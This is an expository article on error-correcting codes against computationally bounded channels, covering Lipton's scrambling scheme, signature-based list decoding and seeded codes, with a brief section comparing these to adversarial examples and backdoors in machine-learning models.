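# Computationally bounded channels in coding theory and what they teach about AI robustness

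## Codes, channels and attackers with limited computation

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some of its symbols change on the way. Phones, hard disks, QR codes and space probes rely on such codes. Coding theory, the branch of mathematics that studies them, grew out of work by Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming in the late 1940s. Much of it concerns how much redundancy a given level of protection requires, which depends on what causes the errors. Protecting against random static takes fairly little redundancy, while protecting against a saboteur who reads the whole transmission and then picks the most damaging changes takes much more. Since the 1990s, theorists have also studied an intermediate case, in which the saboteur still tries to do the most damage but has limited computing power to work out which changes to make.

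An attacker can also make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer by slightly changing its input, and nobody has a general defense. Coding theorists have found that better codes are possible when the attacker has limited computation, which raises the question of whether the same limit could support guarantees for models.

### Rate, distance and decoding

A sender encodes a message of k symbols, often bits, as a longer string of n symbols, called the codeword. The codeword then crosses a channel, which is anything that may alter it, such as a radio link, a scratched disk or an enemy jammer. The receiver gets the altered string and decodes it. In *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise*, Micali, Peikert and colleagues explain that two quantities matter most. The rate, R = k/n, is the message length divided by the codeword length, so a higher rate means less redundancy.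 The error fraction, p, is the share of the codeword's symbols that the channel may change. Engineers want both to be high, but they have to trade one against the other.

A simple code sends every bit three times. Its codewords are 000 and 111, and its rate is 1/3. If the channel flips one bit, a majority vote recovers the original. If it flips two, the vote gives the wrong bit, but a receiver that only checks for errors can still detect one, because a string such as 110 is not a codeword. The number of errors a code can handle depends on the Hamming distance between its codewords, which is the number of positions in which they differ. When every pair of codewords is at distance d or more, fewer than d changes cannot turn one codeword into another, so the receiver can detect them. Fewer than d/2 changes leave the received string closer to the original codeword than to any other, so the receiver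 can correct them.

Error detection is a weaker requirement than error correction, because the receiver may raise an alarm instead of returning the right message. Unique decoding, the stronger form of correction, recovers the one message that the sender sent. List decoding, the weaker form, returns a short list guaranteed to contain that message. If the sender repeats each bit four times and 0011 arrives, a unique decoder can only guess, while a list decoder returns both 0 and 1 and leaves the choice to further evidence. Several of the constructions that exploit an attacker's limited computation start with list decoding and then find a way to discard the wrong candidates.

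### Random noise and worst-case noise

Shannon modelled the channel as a random process. In the standard case for bits, it flips each one independently with probability p. The highest rate at which reliable communication is possible, called the capacity, is then 1 − H(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the binary entropy function. A counting argument shows where the formula comes from. In a long codeword of n bits the channel flips about pn of them, and there are roughly 2^(nH(p)) ways to choose which. A receiver who recovers the message can also work out which bits flipped, so the n bits that arrive must account for both. The error pattern uses up nH(p) bits, and n(1 − H(p)) remain for the message.

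Hamming's model makes no assumption about probabilities. The channel can use the entire codeword to choose which pn symbols to change, and the code must correct the errors whatever the choice. This stricter model is useful because real noise often differs from the statistics an engineer planned for. *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (Guruswami and Smith, 2010) gives the example of concatenated codes, which nest one code inside another. Some of these achieve Shannon's capacity when errors are independent but fail badly when the same number of errors arrives in long bursts, while a code built for Hamming's channel can correct the errors in both cases.

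The Singleton bound limits how many worst-case errors a code can handle. Take a code in which every two codewords differ in at least d positions, and delete the same d − 1 positions from all of them. The shortened strings are still all different, so strings of length n − d + 1 can represent every message, and k ≤ n − d + 1. For long codewords, this means d/n can be at most about 1 − R. A code of rate R can therefore detect worst-case errors in at most a 1 − R fraction of its symbols and uniquely correct them in at most a (1 − R)/2 fraction. At rate 1/2, the limit for unique correction is a quarter of the symbols. Silbak and Wichs note in *Detecting and Correcting Computationally Bounded Errors* that efficient codes reach the Singleton bound when the alphabet is large.

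The situation is worse for bits. By a form of the Plotkin bound, any 2n + 1 binary strings of length n include two that differ in fewer than half their positions. A channel that can change a little over a quarter of the bits can turn either of those codewords into the same string halfway between them, so the receiver cannot tell which was sent. A code that avoids such pairs has at most 2n codewords, and its rate tends to zero as n grows. Unique decoding of binary codes against Hamming's channel is therefore impossible at any useful rate when the error fraction is above 1/4. Shannon's capacity, by contrast, is about 0.19 at p = 1/4 and stays above zero until p = 1/2.

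Suppose p = 0.11. Against random flips the capacity is 1 − H(0.11), or 0.50, so a million-bit message needs a codeword of about two million bits. Against worst-case flips the standard guarantee is the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, 1 − H(2p), or about 0.24. At that rate the same message needs about 4.2 million bits. The bound is proved by picking n-bit codewords one at a time. They must lie more than 2pn apart to correct a fraction p of errors, so each choice rules out the roughly 2^(nH(2p)) strings within that distance of it, which leaves room for about 2^(n(1 − H(2p))) codewords.

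Nobody knows the best possible rate for worst-case flips. The Gilbert–Varshamov figure has proved hard to beat. *Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear Codes and Quantum Codes* (Yuan and Zhu, 2026) increases the number of codewords by a factor of about √n, which barely changes the rate of long codes. The classical upper bound, given in MathWorld's *McEliece-Rodemich-Rumsey-Welch Bound*, is about 0.42 for this example. In August 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof of a slightly lower upper bound for every distance, the first general improvement since 1977 according to MathWorld. The best worst-case rate at p = 0.11 therefore lies between 0.24 and 0.42, below Shannon's 0.50.

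List decoding closes that gap in principle. Some binary codes with rates arbitrarily close to 1 − H(p) can handle any pattern of pn errors, provided the receiver accepts a list of candidate messages of bounded length. Finding such codes with fast decoders is harder. In *Binary Codes for Error Detection and Correction in a Computationally Bounded World*, Silbak and Wichs (2025) compare the rates near p = 1/4. Shannon's formula would allow about 0.188, while the best efficiently list-decodable codes available to them reach about 0.037.

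### Lipton's third channel

Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2024), in *Codes for Adversaries*, argue that for many communication systems Shannon's model is too optimistic and Hamming's too pessimistic. They find their own middle ground by restricting what the attacker can see. A small change in what the attacker sees can sharply change the capacity. In *Communication against restricted adversaries*, Sarwate (2025) describes a jammer who can erase a fraction p of the bits, leaving visible blanks. The capacity is 1 − p, the same as for random erasures, if the jammer sees each bit one step late, but it drops to 1 − 2p if the jammer sees each bit in time to decide whether to erase it.

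Richard Lipton had proposed a different restriction thirty years earlier. In *A new approach to information theory* (Lipton, 1994), a bounded channel has full information and can introduce the most harmful errors that a feasible computation can find, within the limit p. The paper's main claim is that codes that work only on average, against random noise, are good enough for the worst case on such a channel.

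Lipton explained his motive more informally in a later essay, *Worst Case Complexity* (2009). Hamming's channel is a "genius" that can read all the bits and think for as long as it needs. Shannon's is "dumb", a coin-flipper without memory. Noise usually comes from sunspots, electrical effects or reflected signals, and Lipton found it hard to believe that any of these is a genius. He wanted a "reasonable" channel in between. (The essay credits the genius channel to Shannon; a reader's comment pointed out that worst-case errors were Hamming's idea.)

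Later papers gave firmer support to the assumption that a channel has limited computation. Guruswami and Smith observe that natural processes may be unpredictable without being computationally demanding, and that they knew of no channel model in information theory, apart from the purely adversarial ones, that takes more than linear time to simulate. This argument works for natural noise, but less well for a human attacker with a data centre, who may well compute for months. Silbak and Wichs give a better argument for that case. They argue that if finding a harmful error pattern would take longer than the lifetime of the universe, we can safely assume it won't occur. Attacks on AI models come from people with computers, so only the second argument is of much use there, and it holds only if the search really does take that long.

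Lipton's scheme takes just a few steps. Sender and receiver share a short secret seed, which both expand into a long random-looking string. The sender encodes the message with an ordinary code for random noise, obtaining a codeword X. The sender then shuffles the positions of X with a permutation π taken from the shared string, adds a mask s, also from the shared string, and transmits

Y = π(X) ⊕ s,

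where ⊕ flips the bits of one string wherever the other has a 1. The channel adds an error pattern N. The receiver removes the mask and reverses the shuffle, which leaves X ⊕ π⁻¹(N). Because the mask makes Y look like pure noise, the channel learns nothing useful about π, and however cleverly it chose N, the errors land in effectively random places. The ordinary decoder can deal with those. In the example at p = 0.11, the achievable rate climbs from the guaranteed 0.24 back to nearly 0.50.

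If the sender and receiver shared a truly random string as long as the scheme needs, the scheme would also work against a channel with unlimited computing power. Limiting the channel's computation only lets them share a short seed instead, because a computationally limited channel cannot distinguish the string expanded from that seed from a random one. Micali and colleagues criticized the early work for still needing a shared secret in addition to the computational assumption. In their own scheme, the sender signs each message before encoding it, so that the receiver can discard forged entries from a decoded list. This requires no secret shared with the receiver.

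### What a limited attacker cannot do

Proving anything about a bounded channel requires an exact definition of "feasible" and a task that no feasible computation can perform, both of which cryptography provides.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n is at most n^c for some constant c. Theorists usually treat this as the definition of feasible. At n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a billion, which a laptop can do in seconds, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹, which is more than any machine could ever do. The definition describes only how the number of steps grows with n, not how many days or dollars a computation takes at a particular length, so a practical guarantee has to specify a budget.

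A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes. Computing the product takes an instant, but ordinary computers seem to need far too long to recover the primes from it. Most of cryptography requires at least that one-way functions exist, and they are enough to build the kind of generator that Lipton's scheme uses to stretch its seed. No one has proved that they exist. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem by showing that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

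A hash function shortens its input to a fixed-length fingerprint. Since there are more inputs than fingerprints, some inputs must share one. The function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two that do. This illustrates the whole subject, because harmful objects are abundant and safety depends entirely on the difficulty of finding one. Silbak and Wichs point out that collision-resistant hashes are not known to follow from one-way functions, but that cryptographers can build them from nearly every concrete hard problem in use, including factoring.

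A digital signature is a tag that the holder of a secret key attaches to a message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The standard security requirement is that an attacker who has obtained signatures on messages they chose still cannot produce a valid signature on any new message. Such signatures exist if one-way functions exist.

All of these definitions depend on what information the attacker starts with. A non-uniform attacker may start with a fixed piece of precomputed advice, however long it took to produce, such as an attack that someone else found earlier. Every fixed code without randomness that exceeds Hamming's limits has some message and error pattern that defeat it, and a non-uniform attacker can start with that pair instead of searching for it. Silbak and Wichs conclude that codes which benefit from a computing limit must involve randomness, so that advice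 prepared beforehand no longer works.

### From codewords to model inputs

At the end of his essay, Lipton asked whether his methods could work outside information theory. Two weeks later, a reader brought up spam filters in a comment. There, a sender tries to get a message past a classifier and may be a genius, dumb or reasonable in Lipton's sense. Attacks on trained models have since become a large field, and two kinds matter most for the comparison with codes.

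An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the textbook case, someone alters the pixels of a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly, by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier confidently gives it another label. The change corresponds to the channel's errors, and the permitted size of the change corresponds to the error fraction p.

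A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when given a particular input, called the trigger. For example, someone who supplied the training data or trained the model could make a face-recognition system admit anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses. The model performs normally on ordinary inputs, so routine testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor.

| In a code | In a learned model |
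|---|---|
| Sender | Source of the data |
| Codeword | Clean input |
| Channel | Attacker who alters the input |
| Error fraction p | Allowed size of the alteration |
| Receiver | Model |
| Original message | Correct answer |
| Error detection | Refusing to answer or flagging the input |

Hamming's and Lipton's guarantees correspond to two notions of robustness. Let f be the model, x an input with correct answer y, and B(x) the set of altered inputs that the attacker may submit. The model has information-theoretic robustness at x if f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x), so that no successful attack exists. It has computational robustness if every attacker within a stated computing budget has at most a tiny probability of producing an x′ in B(x) with f(x′) ≠ y. Successful attacks may exist, even in huge numbers, as long as an attacker with that budget is very unlikely to find one. Information-theoretic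 robustness implies computational robustness and is harder to achieve, but much work on defences aims for it by trying to make the region around each input free of errors.

The analogy between coding and AI robustness is loose in one important way, because natural inputs are not designed to withstand attack. In coding theory, an engineer spaces the codewords far apart and adds whatever randomness or signature the proof requires. Nobody prepares a photograph of a street sign this way, so the model has to learn from examples how to use whatever redundancy the image has. Theorists have constructed classification tasks whose inputs do carry something like a signature, and a computationally robust classifier exists for those tasks. Backdoors fit the analogy even less well. The attacker tampers with the model before it receives any input, and the party facing a hard search may be the defender,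 who has to find a trigger among an astronomical number of possible inputs.

Limiting attackers to feasible computation made it possible to protect codes even at rates and error fractions where successful attacks provably exist. Whether the same limit can protect learned models depends on having a computationally hard problem that the attacker must solve and a way to build that problem into the inputs or the model. Model developers mostly lack the control that code designers have over both.

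## Better rates when the sender holds a secret key

Lipton's scrambling scheme and the signature scheme of Micali and colleagues both withstand more errors than Hamming's limits allow. Lipton's scheme works even against a channel with unlimited computing power if the shared key is long enough, but such a channel could break the signature scheme.

### Scrambling the codeword

Shuffling helps because flips aimed at particular positions can often defeat codes designed for random noise. Suppose a 1,000-bit codeword consists of 100 blocks of ten bits, and the decoder can repair up to two flips in each block. If the block positions aren't secret, a channel that may flip 110 bits can put three flips into each of 36 blocks, too many for the decoder to repair. If the sender has secretly shuffled the positions, the same 110 flips land at random positions once the receiver reverses the shuffle. Only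 about nine blocks then get three or more flips, and an outer layer of coding can correct those.

Without the mask, a channel that knows the message could compute the unshuffled codeword X, compare it with the transmitted string, and learn something about the shuffle. *What can cryptography do for coding theory?* (Smith, 2009) gives a short proof that the mask prevents this. The mask s is uniformly random, so the transmitted string Y = π(X) ⊕ s is too, whichever shuffle π the sender used. Y therefore contains no information about π, and neither does the error pattern N that the channel computes from Y. When the receiver applies π⁻¹ to N, the result is equally likely to be any pattern with that number of flips, and a code for random noise corrects nearly all of those. The proof holds even if the channel has unlimited computing time.

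The drawback is that the key is long. Specifying a shuffle of n positions takes log₂(n!) bits, and the mask takes another n, so a million-bit codeword needs about 19.5 million secret bits. *Scrambling Adversarial Errors Using Few Random Bits* (Smith, 2006) cut the key to slightly more than n bits, nearly all of them for the mask. It did this by drawing the shuffle from a much smaller family, in which only small groups of positions have to move as if at random.

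Lipton's short seed can replace this long key if the channel's computation is limited. A pseudorandom generator expands the seed into a string that no feasible test can distinguish from truly random bits. Suppose some feasible channel often caused decoding errors when the key was an expanded seed, although it almost never does when the key is truly random. Anyone could then test a string of unknown origin by using it as the key for a trial transmission, running the channel on the codeword, and checking whether the message is decoded incorrectly. Every step is feasible, so this would be a feasible test that distinguishes expanded seeds from random strings, and no such test exists if the generator is secure.

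Zvi Galil, Moti Yung and Xiangdong Yu limited the channel's memory instead of its time, as Lipton recalls in *Strong Codes For Weak Channels* (2010). According to *Worst Case Complexity*, they didn't need one-way functions or any other unproven assumption, because Noam Nisan had already built a generator whose output is provably indistinguishable from random for any computation whose memory grows only logarithmically with the size of its input.

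Scrambling is awkward to use for more than one message. If the sender scrambles two codewords X₁ and X₂ with the same shuffle and mask, the channel can combine the two transmissions:

(π(X₁) ⊕ s) ⊕ (π(X₂) ⊕ s) = π(X₁ ⊕ X₂).

The mask has cancelled out, and a channel that knows both messages starts to learn the shuffle. So each message needs an unused part of the key, and the sender and receiver both have to keep track of which part comes next. Micali and colleagues point out that if the two lose synchronization, say after a hardware failure, later messages will decode incorrectly.

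### Signing the message

In the 2005 scheme of Micali and colleagues, the sender generates a signing key and a matching public key. The receiver needs one error-free copy of the public key, and the channel may have a copy too. The scheme works with any code that has an efficient list decoder.

1. The sender keeps a counter t, which goes up by one with every message. To send a message m, the sender signs m and t together, which gives a signature σ.
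2. The sender encodes the triple (m, t, σ) as one codeword.
3. The channel changes up to a fraction p of the symbols.
4. The receiver list-decodes what arrives and gets a short list of candidate triples. The receiver checks each signature with the public key and discards the triples that fail.
5. Among the triples that remain, the receiver picks the one with the highest counter and outputs its message.

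The counter is necessary because the channel can copy parts of an earlier codeword into the current one and so get the earlier triple, with its genuine signature, onto the receiver's list. The receiver uses the counter to identify the latest genuine message. A timestamp would also work, even from a clock that is wrong, as long as its values always increase. Micali and colleagues compare the scheme to the old advice to date and sign one's letters.

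A small example uses a Reed–Solomon code, which treats the k symbols to be sent as the coefficients of a polynomial and transmits the polynomial's values at n points. Two different such polynomials agree at no more than k − 1 points. In this example, k = 9 and n = 100, and the symbols are large enough for nine of them to hold a short message, a counter and a signature. An efficient algorithm by Venkatesan Guruswami and Madhu Sudan finds every codeword that agrees with the received string in at least √(kn) = 30 positions.

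Suppose the sender's 41st message was "close valve 3" and the 42nd is "open valve 3". The channel leaves 34 symbols of the new codeword unchanged, replaces 33 with symbols from the previous codeword, and replaces the other 33 with symbols from a codeword it has made up for "open valve 7", with counter 43 and an invented signature. All three codewords are on the list because each agrees with the received string in at least 30 positions. No other codeword can be on it, because a fourth would agree with each of these three in at most eight positions, and therefore with the received string in at most 24.

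| Candidate message | Counter | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Open valve 7 | 43 | Invalid |
| Open valve 3 | 42 | Valid |
| Close valve 3 | 41 | Valid |

The receiver discards the first candidate and prefers the second to the third. This gives the right answer even though the channel changed 66% of the symbols. If the channel had no computing limit, no code of this rate could guarantee unique decoding when more than about 46% of the symbols were changed.

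*Cryptographic Error Correction*, Peikert's doctoral thesis (2006), shows how the receiver can save some work. If the receiver checks the candidates in descending order of counter, it can stop at the first valid signature, so here it would never check the third. When there are few errors, the receiver doesn't need to make a list or check signatures at all. If the received string is close enough to some codeword, the channel could not have produced it from any other codeword, and a fast conventional decoder will find the right one. For a Reed–Solomon code of rate 0.16, this shortcut works up to an error fraction of about 24%.

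### Why the signature has to share the codeword

Micali and colleagues report that encoding the message and the signature in separate sections of the transmission, which might seem simpler, gives no improvement, and a short calculation shows why.

At a rate of 0.16, the conventional limit is 42%. Suppose the signature section fills 30% of the transmission and the message section fills the other 70%. By the Singleton bound, there are two messages whose encodings in the message section differ in at most 54% of the transmission's symbols. Suppose the sender transmits one of these messages and later the other. During the second transmission, the channel overwrites the signature section, 30% of the symbols, with the old signature. It also changes another 12% of the symbols, in the message section, to match the old message. The received transmission then differs from the first one in at most 42%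 of its symbols, all of them in the message section.

A channel could have produced the same string during the first transmission by changing those 42%, since anyone can work out how the sender encodes the second message. A receiver who keeps no record of earlier messages must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. A longer signature section doesn't help. Once it takes up more than 42%, the message section has less than 58%, and a channel that corrupts 42% leaves fewer intact symbols than the message contains.

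Encoding everything together defeats this attack. During the first transmission, the channel cannot predict which string to aim for, because every part of the second codeword depends on a signature the sender has not yet made. During the second transmission, the new signature survives whenever the new message does, because the decoder recovers them together.

The signature and counter take up little space in a long message. Micali and colleagues give each about √k symbols for a message of k symbols, so a million-symbol message needs about a thousand for each, or 0.2% in total. Peikert notes that a designer can choose longer signatures for a stronger security guarantee, which lowers the rate somewhat.

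### From a wrong decoding to a forged signature

Micali and colleagues prove that the scheme is secure by showing how to use any channel that defeats it to forge signatures. In the proof, the channel has the public key, chooses every message the sender transmits, sees each codeword, and can make at most pn changes to it before it reaches the receiver. The channel succeeds if the receiver ever outputs a message different from the one sent.

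As in the standard security requirement for signatures, the forger may request signatures on anything and must then produce a valid one on something new. The forger runs the channel as a subprogram and acts as the sender. Whenever the channel chooses a message m, the forger attaches the current counter t, requests a signature σ, encodes the triple and passes the codeword to the channel. These codewords are distributed exactly like the real sender's. When the channel returns a corrupted codeword, the forger list-decodes it and checks the signatures, as the receiver would.

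The true triple (m, t, σ) is on the list because the channel made no more than pn changes. The receiver can therefore decode incorrectly only if the list also contains a different message with a valid signature and a counter of t or higher. The forger has never requested a signature for any counter above t, and for t it has requested one only for m. That other triple is therefore a forgery, so the forger outputs it and stops. The forger succeeds essentially as often as the channel causes a decoding error.

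List decoding guarantees that the right message is on the list, whatever the channel's computing power. The scheme needs signatures to be hard to forge only so that the receiver can rule out the wrong messages. A channel with unlimited computing power could forge a signature, and Micali and colleagues prove that no scheme with a receiver like this one can withstand such a channel at high error fractions.

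Peikert works out how much more computing the forger does than the channel. For each message, the forger requests one signature, runs the list decoder once, and checks one signature per candidate. The list decoder has to be fast because an infeasibly slow forger wouldn't contradict the security of the signature scheme. The count also shows how much computing a successful channel would need. Suppose that forging a signature takes 2¹²⁸ steps, that the channel attacks a million messages, and that the forger's extra work on each takes 2⁴⁰ steps. The extra work totals about 2⁶⁰ steps, which is negligible next to 2¹²⁸, so a successful channel would itself need nearly 2¹²⁸ steps.

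If the sender and receiver share a key, they can replace the signature with a message authentication code, a tag that only holders of the key can make or check. These tags are usually shorter and faster to compute than signatures. The proof becomes slightly weaker, because the forger can no longer check which candidate has a valid tag and has to pick one at random. Some authentication codes are secure even against computationally unlimited attackers. Langberg's private codes, from *Private codes or Succinct random codes that are (almost) perfect* (2004), are essentially this version of the scheme. They withstand a computationally unlimited channel with a shared key of only about log n bits, but they have no efficient decoder in general.

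### How many more errors the codes correct

The signature scheme can correct the same fraction of errors as its list decoder. For Reed–Solomon codes, the Guruswami–Sudan algorithm handles a fraction 1 − √R, compared with (1 − R)/2 for unique decoding against a channel with no computing limit. The difference is (1 − √R)²/2, which is positive at every rate below 1 and largest at low rates. At R = 0.16, the scheme corrects errors in 60% of the symbols, compared with 42% for unique decoding.

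Scrambling can also use Reed–Solomon codes. Parikshit Gopalan, Lipton and Yan Zong Ding analysed this combination in 2004 and showed that it corrects a fraction of errors equal to the smaller of 1 − √R and 1 − 2R, where R is the rate. This matches the signature scheme up to a rate of 1/4, is lower above that, and is no better than conventional decoding from 1/3 upwards. Their analysis relies on special properties of Reed–Solomon codes, so each new family of codes needs a new analysis. The signature scheme works with any efficient list decoder, so it improves automatically when a better decoder appears.

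Guruswami and Atri Rudra soon presented folded Reed–Solomon codes in *Explicit Codes Achieving List Decoding Capacity*. These codes bundle neighbouring symbols of a codeword into larger ones and allow efficient list decoding up to an error fraction of almost 1 − R. Peikert's thesis already uses them, and the journal version of the signature paper, *Optimal error correction for computationally bounded noise* (Micali, Peikert and colleagues, 2010), gives 1 − R as its bound for large alphabets. No scheme can do better, because even random errors, which a channel can produce with hardly any computation, make reliable communication impossible beyond that point.

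| Rate R | No computing limit | Scrambled Reed–Solomon | Signed Reed–Solomon | Signed folded Reed–Solomon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 48% | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| 0.16 | 42% | 60% | 60% | 84% |
| 0.30 | 35% | 40% | 45% | 70% |
| 0.50 | 25% | no gain | 29% | 50% |

For bits, the signature scheme raises the limit on the error fraction from 1/4 to 1/2, the point at which Shannon's capacity reaches zero, but its rate is low near that limit. At an error fraction of 1/2 − γ, the best codes available to Micali and colleagues in 2005 have a rate proportional to γ⁴, while Shannon's capacity is proportional to γ² when γ is small. At an error fraction of 0.45, the rate is about six in a million times an unspecified constant, while the capacity is about 0.007. Scrambling does much better because it can use any efficient code for random noise, and so gets close to capacity at every error fraction.

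Guruswami and Smith later closed this gap for channels limited to a polynomial amount of computation fixed in advance, such as n³. Their binary codes allow efficient list decoding at rates close to 1 − H(p) against such channels, and adding signatures makes the decoding unique without a shared secret. The designer has to generate part of the code at random. The resulting code is very likely to be good, but they knew of no efficient way to certify that a particular code is.

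## Better rates with only public randomness

With the signature scheme, the receiver needs no secret, but the sender still has to guard a signing key and keep a counter. Several senders can't easily share one counter, and the security proof assumes that the channel corrupts each codeword before seeing the next. That assumption fails for stored data. An attacker with access to an archive could wait for version 43 of a file and then copy enough of its codeword over version 42's. Version 43 would then appear on the receiver's list with a genuine signature and a higher counter, so anyone trying to read version 42 would get version 43.

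*Transparent Error Correcting in a Computationally Bounded World* (Grossman, Holmgren and Yogev, 2020) replaced the key and the counter with a random string that everyone, including the attacker, may know.

### A public seed

In a seeded code, the sender and receiver agree on a random string, the seed, and the channel learns it too. An attacker who is given the seed can run any feasible computation before choosing a message m and a string that differs from m's codeword in at most a fraction p of the symbols. The attacker wins if the receiver decodes that string to anything other than m. The code is secure if every feasible attacker has a negligible chance of winning.

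Unlike an ordinary code, a seeded code may contain many pairs of codewords that are too close together, as long as nobody can feasibly find one. Grossman and colleagues call this weaker property pseudodistance. It isn't enough for decoding. In their example, the code encodes messages with a scrambled permutation of all n-bit strings. Nobody can feasibly find two messages whose codewords differ in far fewer than n/2 bits, but every n-bit string is a codeword, so the receiver can't correct even one flipped bit.

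They therefore combine pseudodistance with list decoding. The receiver lists the codewords within pn changes of the received string and picks the closest. If the list contained two codewords, they would be within 2pn changes of each other, and anyone could find the pair by running the attacker and then the list decoder. So the receiver decodes correctly as long as finding two codewords that close together is infeasible.

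To make close pairs hard to find, the sender appends a short hash h(m) to the message, scrambles the result with a public permutation π, and encodes it with a list-decodable code C:

c = C(π(m, h(m))).

For any two messages and any hash value for the first, the permutation almost certainly leaves only a handful of hash values for the second that would put the two codewords close together. If h behaves like a random function, an attacker who computes T hashes can try about T² pairs, and each pair has roughly a 1 in 2^ℓ chance of producing close codewords, where ℓ is the length of the hash in bits. With a 256-bit hash and 2⁸⁰ computations, the attacker's chance of success is about 2⁻⁹⁶, times a small factor.

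The proof's weak point is its assumption that h is two-input correlation intractable, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs whose hashes stand in a rare relation to each other. Grossman and colleagues could establish this property only in the random oracle model, which replaces the hash with a truly random function that everyone can query but that has no code to inspect. An attacker can study the code of a real hash function, and nobody knew how to build one with this property from a standard assumption.

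Under this assumption, their codes correct a fraction p of errors at a rate close to 1 − p, for any p below 1/2. This matches the rate of the signed folded Reed–Solomon codes over the same range but requires no secret. The symbols do have to grow, though slowly, as messages get longer.

### Folding a hash into every symbol

Silbak and Wichs reached the same rates from standard assumptions, with symbols of fixed size and a receiver who doesn't need the seed in advance. Their idea is easiest to see in a code that only detects errors. The sender draws a random seed r, which selects one function h_r from a family of hash functions, and computes h_r(m). The sender then cuts the message into n pieces and attaches the seed and the hash to each:

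(m₁, r, h_r(m)), (m₂, r, h_r(m)), …, (m_n, r, h_r(m)).

Each bracket is one symbol of the codeword. The receiver checks that all copies of the seed and hash agree and that the hash matches the message. Suppose the channel changes 99 symbols out of 100. The remaining symbol still contains the true seed and hash, so the other 99 must contain the same values or the receiver will raise an alarm. To pass off a different message m′, the channel therefore needs h_r(m′) = h_r(m), which is a hash collision.

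The copies take up little space only if the pieces are long. With a 256-bit seed and a 256-bit hash, pieces of 25,600 bits give a rate of 0.98. To shorten the symbols, Silbak and Wichs replace the copies with a low-rate code, the control code, that spreads the seed and hash over all n symbols. To correct errors as well as detect them, they also encode the message with a list-decodable code, the data code. The sender's steps are:

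1. Take the seed r and compute the hash y = h_r(m).
2. Encode m with the data code, whose rate is close to 1 − p, to get n data symbols.
3. Encode the pair (r, y) with the control code to get n control symbols.
4. Join the first data symbol to the first control symbol, the second to the second, and so on. Each joined pair is one symbol of the codeword.

The receiver reverses this:

1. Split each received symbol into its data part and its control part.
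2. Uniquely decode the control parts to get a seed and a hash.
3. Re-encode that seed and hash, and raise an alarm if the result differs from the received control parts in more than pn places.
4. List-decode the data parts to get the candidate messages.
5. Output the first candidate whose hash, computed with the decoded seed, equals the decoded hash. Raise an alarm if there is none.

As a small example, suppose the control code is a Reed–Solomon code with n = 1,000 and 10-bit symbols. The 512 bits of seed and hash fill 52 symbols, which the code encodes as 1,000 symbols. Any two control codewords then differ in at least 949 places, so the receiver can recover the seed and hash despite up to 474 symbol errors. If each data symbol has 990 bits, the control symbols take up 1% of the transmission.

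Joining the symbols, which Silbak and Wichs call folding, solves the problem that made separate signature sections fail. If the seed and hash had their own short section, the channel could destroy it by concentrating a few errors there. After folding, a channel that changes 30% of the symbols damages at most 30% of the control symbols.

### Why a decoding error gives a hash collision

Suppose a channel with any amount of computing power changes at most pn symbols, with p below 1/2. The control code still recovers the true seed r and the true hash h_r(m), because it can correct errors in almost half of its symbols. The true message m is on the list, because the data code can list-decode pn errors.

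The receiver makes an error only if it reaches another candidate m′ before m and h_r(m′) = h_r(m). In that case, anyone who runs the channel and then the receiver's list decoder finds two different messages with the same hash. Both programs are feasible, so a channel that often caused decoding errors would give a feasible way to find collisions.

The third decoding step extends the protection beyond pn errors. In the example, let p = 0.3, so the receiver accepts a seed and hash only if their control codeword is within 300 places of the received string. A false control codeword differs from the true one in at least 949 places, so the channel must change at least 649 symbols for the receiver to accept it. With fewer changes, any seed and hash that the receiver accepts are the true ones. The true message may have dropped off the list, but a false one passes only if there is a hash collision.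 The receiver therefore corrects up to 300 errors, and from 301 to 648 it either returns the right message or raises an alarm.

### The rates, and what the proof spends to get them

The data code sets the rate, apart from the small share that the control symbols take. If a data symbol has w bits and a control symbol has v bits, the rate is

R = R_data × w/(w + v),

where R_data is the rate of the data code. Guruswami and Rudra's codes allow R_data to be as close to 1 − p as the designer likes, and making w much larger than v brings the second factor close to 1.

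At p = 0.3 the code has a rate of about 0.7, while the Singleton bound allows at most 0.4 against a computationally unbounded channel. A million-bit message therefore needs about 1.43 million bits instead of at least 2.5 million. At p = 0.45 the two rates are 0.55 and 0.10. The construction works only up to p = 1/2. The signature scheme can exceed that limit, but only because it uses a key and a counter.

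The gain is larger for detection. Against an unlimited channel, a code of rate 0.9 can detect errors in at most 10% of the symbols. Silbak and Wichs detect errors in nearly all the symbols with a rate near 1. A single code with a rate of about 0.9 can also correct errors in 10% of the symbols and detect them in up to about 90%.

These figures hold in the limit of very large symbols. To get within 0.04 of the ideal rate, the proof uses data symbols of at least 10¹⁰ bits, or more than a gigabyte each. The proof doesn't minimize this size, because it is meant to show that the size need not grow with the message. A practical design would use smaller symbols and accept a lower rate.

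### Fresh seeds and fixed seeds

The sender can use the construction in two ways. In a randomized code, the sender draws a new seed for every message. The attacker may choose the message, but only before the sender draws the seed. The attacker then sees the codeword, from which anyone can read the seed, and chooses the errors. In a self-seeded code, the sender draws one seed, publishes it and uses it for every message. The attacker can run any feasible computation on the seed before choosing both the message and the errors.

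| Type of code | Who needs the seed in advance | When the attacker chooses the message | Hash function that suffices for large symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | Nobody | Before the sender draws the seed | Universal one-way |
| Seeded | Sender and receiver | After seeing the seed | Collision-resistant |
| Self-seeded | Sender | After seeing the seed | Collision-resistant |

The order determines what kind of collision the attacker has to find. If the seed is fixed, the attacker can use any two messages with the same hash. With a fresh seed, the attacker has already committed to m and must find a second message with the same hash as m. For an ideal 128-bit hash, finding any matching pair takes about 2⁶⁴ attempts, while matching a given message takes about 2¹²⁸. A hash family that resists the second kind of attack is called universal one-way, and cryptographers can build one from any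 one-way function. Randomized codes therefore need a weaker assumption than self-seeded ones, and Silbak and Wichs prove that neither type can beat the Singleton bound without the corresponding assumption.

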